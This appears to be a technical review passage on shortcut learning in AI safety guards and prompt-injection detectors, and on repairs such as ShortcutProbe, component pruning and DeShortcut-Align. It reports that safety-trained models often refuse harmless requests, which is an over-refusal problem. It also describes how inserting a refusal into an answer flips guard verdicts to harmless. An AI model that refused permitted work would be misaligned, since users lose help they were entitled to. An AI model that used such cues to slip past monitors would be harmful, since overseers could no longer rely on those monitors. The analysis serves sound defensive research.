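Just Train Twice helped on four datasets but made results worse on CelebA, possibly because it lacked the validation labels it was designed to use. The gains came with lower average accuracy, which on CheXpert fell from 90.8% to 75.2% with Just Train Twice and to 79.0% with ShortcutProbe. ShortcutProbe also helped somewhat when its directions were replaced with random ones, so part of its benefit does not come from finding the right shortcut.

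Group DRO only slightly improved accuracy on animal photographs whose settings were absent from the training data. Zheng and colleagues list its accuracy as 77.6%, compared with 75.9% for ordinary training and 90.5% for ShortcutProbe.

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both need training examples in which the cue and the label disagree. In WildGuardMix, the group of harmful refusals is empty, so group DRO has no loss to minimise there. An early model that treats every refusal as harmless makes no mistakes on refusals, so Just Train Twice has no refusals to give more weight. It would instead give more weight to harmless answers that comply, which teaches a guard only that compliance can be harmless. Generative classifiers don't need groups or an early model's errors, but they can still follow a cue that predicts the label better than the intended feature does.

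### Switching off parts of a trained guard

Feng and colleagues reduced the effect of refusals on finished guards without retraining them. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between words, and neurons, which process it further. The researchers kept all the weights fixed and searched for a way to divide these components into two sets. One set had to reproduce the guard's ordinary verdicts, and the other had to reproduce the mistakes that refusals cause. By default, the search minimised this sum:

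10 × (loss on ordinary verdicts) + (loss on the mistakes) + 10 × (size of the set to remove)

It used up to 300 cases in which an inserted refusal had changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless, plus 150 ordinary answers. So the developer has to know the cue and have examples of it working. The researchers then permanently switched off the set responsible for the mistakes, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components. These are the averages for seven guards, on WildGuard's test set unless stated otherwise:

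| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed by a refusal at the start | 16.39% | 3.44% |
| Verdicts changed by a refusal in the middle | 7.66% | 2.28% |
| Verdicts changed by a refusal at the end | 12.17% | 2.82% |
| Verdicts changed by a refusal at the start, BeaverTails dataset | 17.00% | 4.00% |
| F1 for harm, unaltered answers | 75.26 | 74.96 |
| Share of harmful answers caught, unaltered answers | 71.63% | 76.70% |
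| F1 for recognising refusals (five guards) | 87.06 | 86.58 |

The search used only WildGuardMix examples with refusals at the start of the answer. Results also improved for refusals in other positions and on BeaverTails, which is good evidence that the repair does more than block particular inputs.

Some of the improvement may come from guards flagging more answers in general. After the change, they caught more harmful answers but F1 stayed about the same, so precision fell. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the published figures imply that precision fell from about 70% to 56%, with roughly twice as many false alarms. If a guard gives every answer a higher harm score, inserting a refusal is also less likely to push the score below the threshold. Increased flagging cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen3Guard's error rate fell from 6.03% to zero with almost no loss of precision.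 Comparing the guards before and after the change at the same false alarm rate would show how much of the improvement comes from increased flagging.

The results also depend on which components are switched off. Switching off only neurons in WildGuard stopped refusals at the start of answers from changing any verdicts, but reduced F1 for harm from 75.85 to 41.56. Switching off only attention heads preserved F1 but left an error rate of 16.01%. Switching off both resulted in an error rate of 2.85% and an F1 of 76.32.

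When Tasawong and colleagues subtracted the effect of harm-associated words from WildGuard's output, precision rose and recall fell. Subtracting the effect of safe-associated words instead raised recall from 93.6% to 95.0% and lowered precision from 69.2% to 65.1%. The best setting raised average F1 only from 79.6 to 80.8.

They therefore conclude that developers have to strengthen the intended features as well as reduce shortcut use. Subtracting the influence of keywords does not teach a guard to recognize intent. If the cue kept the guard from learning the intended feature properly, as the fading-gradient account predicts, removing the cue leaves a weak classifier.

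### Seven repairs that did not close the gap

Malicious-prompt detectors are a harder case because the source dataset itself is the shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tried seven standard repairs on linear probes, six of them on Llama-3.1-8B. The probes' AUROC on that model was 0.084 lower on held-out datasets than in cross-validation. The table shows how each repair changed overall held-out performance:

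| Repair | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train features from which a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
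| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist. For the repair in the first row, no setting both improved accuracy and gave stable results across random starts.

Removing the dataset-identifying directions had large effects that mostly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of malicious emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attacks appear in the results of software tools. Removing 16 random directions changed overall performance by only 0.02 points, so the effects come from the information in the dataset-identifying directions. Some of that information was evidently misleading on LLMail and useful on InjecAgent. The layout of a tool result, for example, identifies InjecAgent but may also help a probe find instructions that don't belong there.

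A more basic limitation of reweighting is that it cannot supply missing examples. Every prompt in Dolly is benign, and changing the weights does not add the malicious prompts in Dolly's style that a probe would need in order to learn to ignore that style.

### DeShortcut-Align and the cue that takes over

DeShortcut-Align, by Liu and colleagues, is designed to remove two shortcuts from reasoning models during safety training. One is reliance on alarming words, which leads models to refuse harmless requests. The other is reliance on the chat template, the fixed markers that a chat system puts around each user's message. Models refuse fewer harmful requests without it.

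The method first masks each word of a harmful request in turn to find the words that most affect the refusal. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests using the same words, which are added to the training data. To reduce reliance on the template, the method trains the model to give the same safe answer when it cannot attend to the template's markers.

The paper reports that the method reduces dependence on the template by up to 72% and refusals of harmless requests by over 58%. Dependence is how much the share of harmful requests refused drops when the template is missing. The table shows this share with and without the template, averaged over three benchmarks, with standard training before each arrow and DeShortcut-Align after it. "Examples" means training on example answers, and "RL" means reinforcement learning.

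| Model and training | Harmful requests refused, with template | Harmful requests refused, without template | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, examples | 90.2% → 86.1% | 77.4% → 82.5% | 48.7% → 33.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, RL | 99.9% → 97.1% | 93.4% → 93.4% | 74.3% → 31.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B, examples | 95.4% → 88.6% | 87.8% → 84.7% | 45.0% → 22.7% |
| DeepSeek 14B, RL | 99.5% → 95.0% | 87.9% → 91.3% | 42.3% → 20.3% |
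| Qwen3 4B, examples | 94.8% → 88.1% | 79.0% → 75.2% | 43.0% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, RL | 99.6% → 98.3% | 86.1% → 92.9% | 34.0% → 18.7% |

The 72% figure comes from the first row, where the drop shrank from 12.8 to 3.6 points. More than two-fifths of that change came from the model refusing fewer harmful requests under normal conditions, as did essentially all of the reduction in the second row. In two other rows, the model refused fewer harmful requests both with and without the template, so a smaller drop doesn't always mean a safer model.

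The claim about harmless requests is better supported. In the second row, refusals of harmless requests fell by 43 points while refusals of harmful ones fell by 3, so the model became better at telling them apart. It still refused far more harmless requests than it did before any safety training, when it refused 1.7% of them.

The most informative experiment applied each repair separately to the 7B model during reinforcement learning:

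| Repairs applied | Harmless requests refused | Drop without the template, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 6.5 |
| Alarming words only | 28.7% | 12.9 |
| Template only | 70.0% | 2.6 |
| Both | 31.0% | 3.6 |

Correcting only the reliance on words nearly doubled the dependence on the template. When Liu and colleagues trained with both repairs, the drop in refusals without the template also rose temporarily to about 65 points, before the template repair took effect. They interpret this as a shift from one shortcut to the other. Some of the increase could also come from the model becoming less inclined to refuse in general, which would show most without the template, where it was not already refusing almost everything.

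### Why one repair can strengthen another shortcut

Error-minimising training should produce a shift like this when several cues are available. Suppose a filter can use two cues, A and B, which match the label in 95% and 93% of cases, and an intended feature that matches it in 90%. If all three are independent given the label, their log-odds weights are 2.94, 2.59 and 2.20. Any two together outweigh the third, so the best rule is a majority vote.

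A developer now uses counterfactual pairs to make A uninformative. Its weight falls to zero, and B outweighs the intended feature whenever they disagree. The new rule follows B alone:

| Test data | Accuracy before the repair | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 93% |
| Cue A reversed | 84.5% | 93% |
| Cue B reversed | 86.5% | 7% |

After the repair, the intended feature never decides the verdict, though it previously did whenever cues A and B disagreed. An evaluator who tests only cue A sees an improvement of 8.5 points and may wrongly conclude that the repair worked.

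To find such a shift, the evaluator has to reverse every known cue, separately and in combination, before and after the repair. Detecting unidentified cues requires held-out sources, preferably several that differ in format and wording. For the guards that Feng and colleagues repaired, the evaluator would check whether verdicts depend more than before on alarming words or on the preceding prompt.

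Liu and colleagues tried to rule out other shortcuts by testing the model on three kinds of jailbreak. Their method raised the average share of attacks refused from 82.7% to 91.7% after training on examples, and from 92.7% to 97.7% after reinforcement learning. They take this as confirmation that the model evaluates harmful intent instead of using another shortcut. The results show better resistance to these attacks, but every request in the test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Adding harmless requests in the style of the same attacks would make the test more informative.

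*The Illusion of Intent* proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains probes on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In what it describes as a preliminary pilot study, the paper reports that the method substantially improves performance on prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The approach is sensible because a probe cannot separate such pairs by vocabulary alone, but success on them shows only that the probe no longer depends on the shared words. Lie probes trained on conflicting instructions and test-awareness probes with paired training raise the same problem, because some of their success came on tests that broke the same correlations as their training data. A stronger test of Contrastive Intent Probing would use pairs matched in some other way, such as by sentence form or length, from datasets not used in training.
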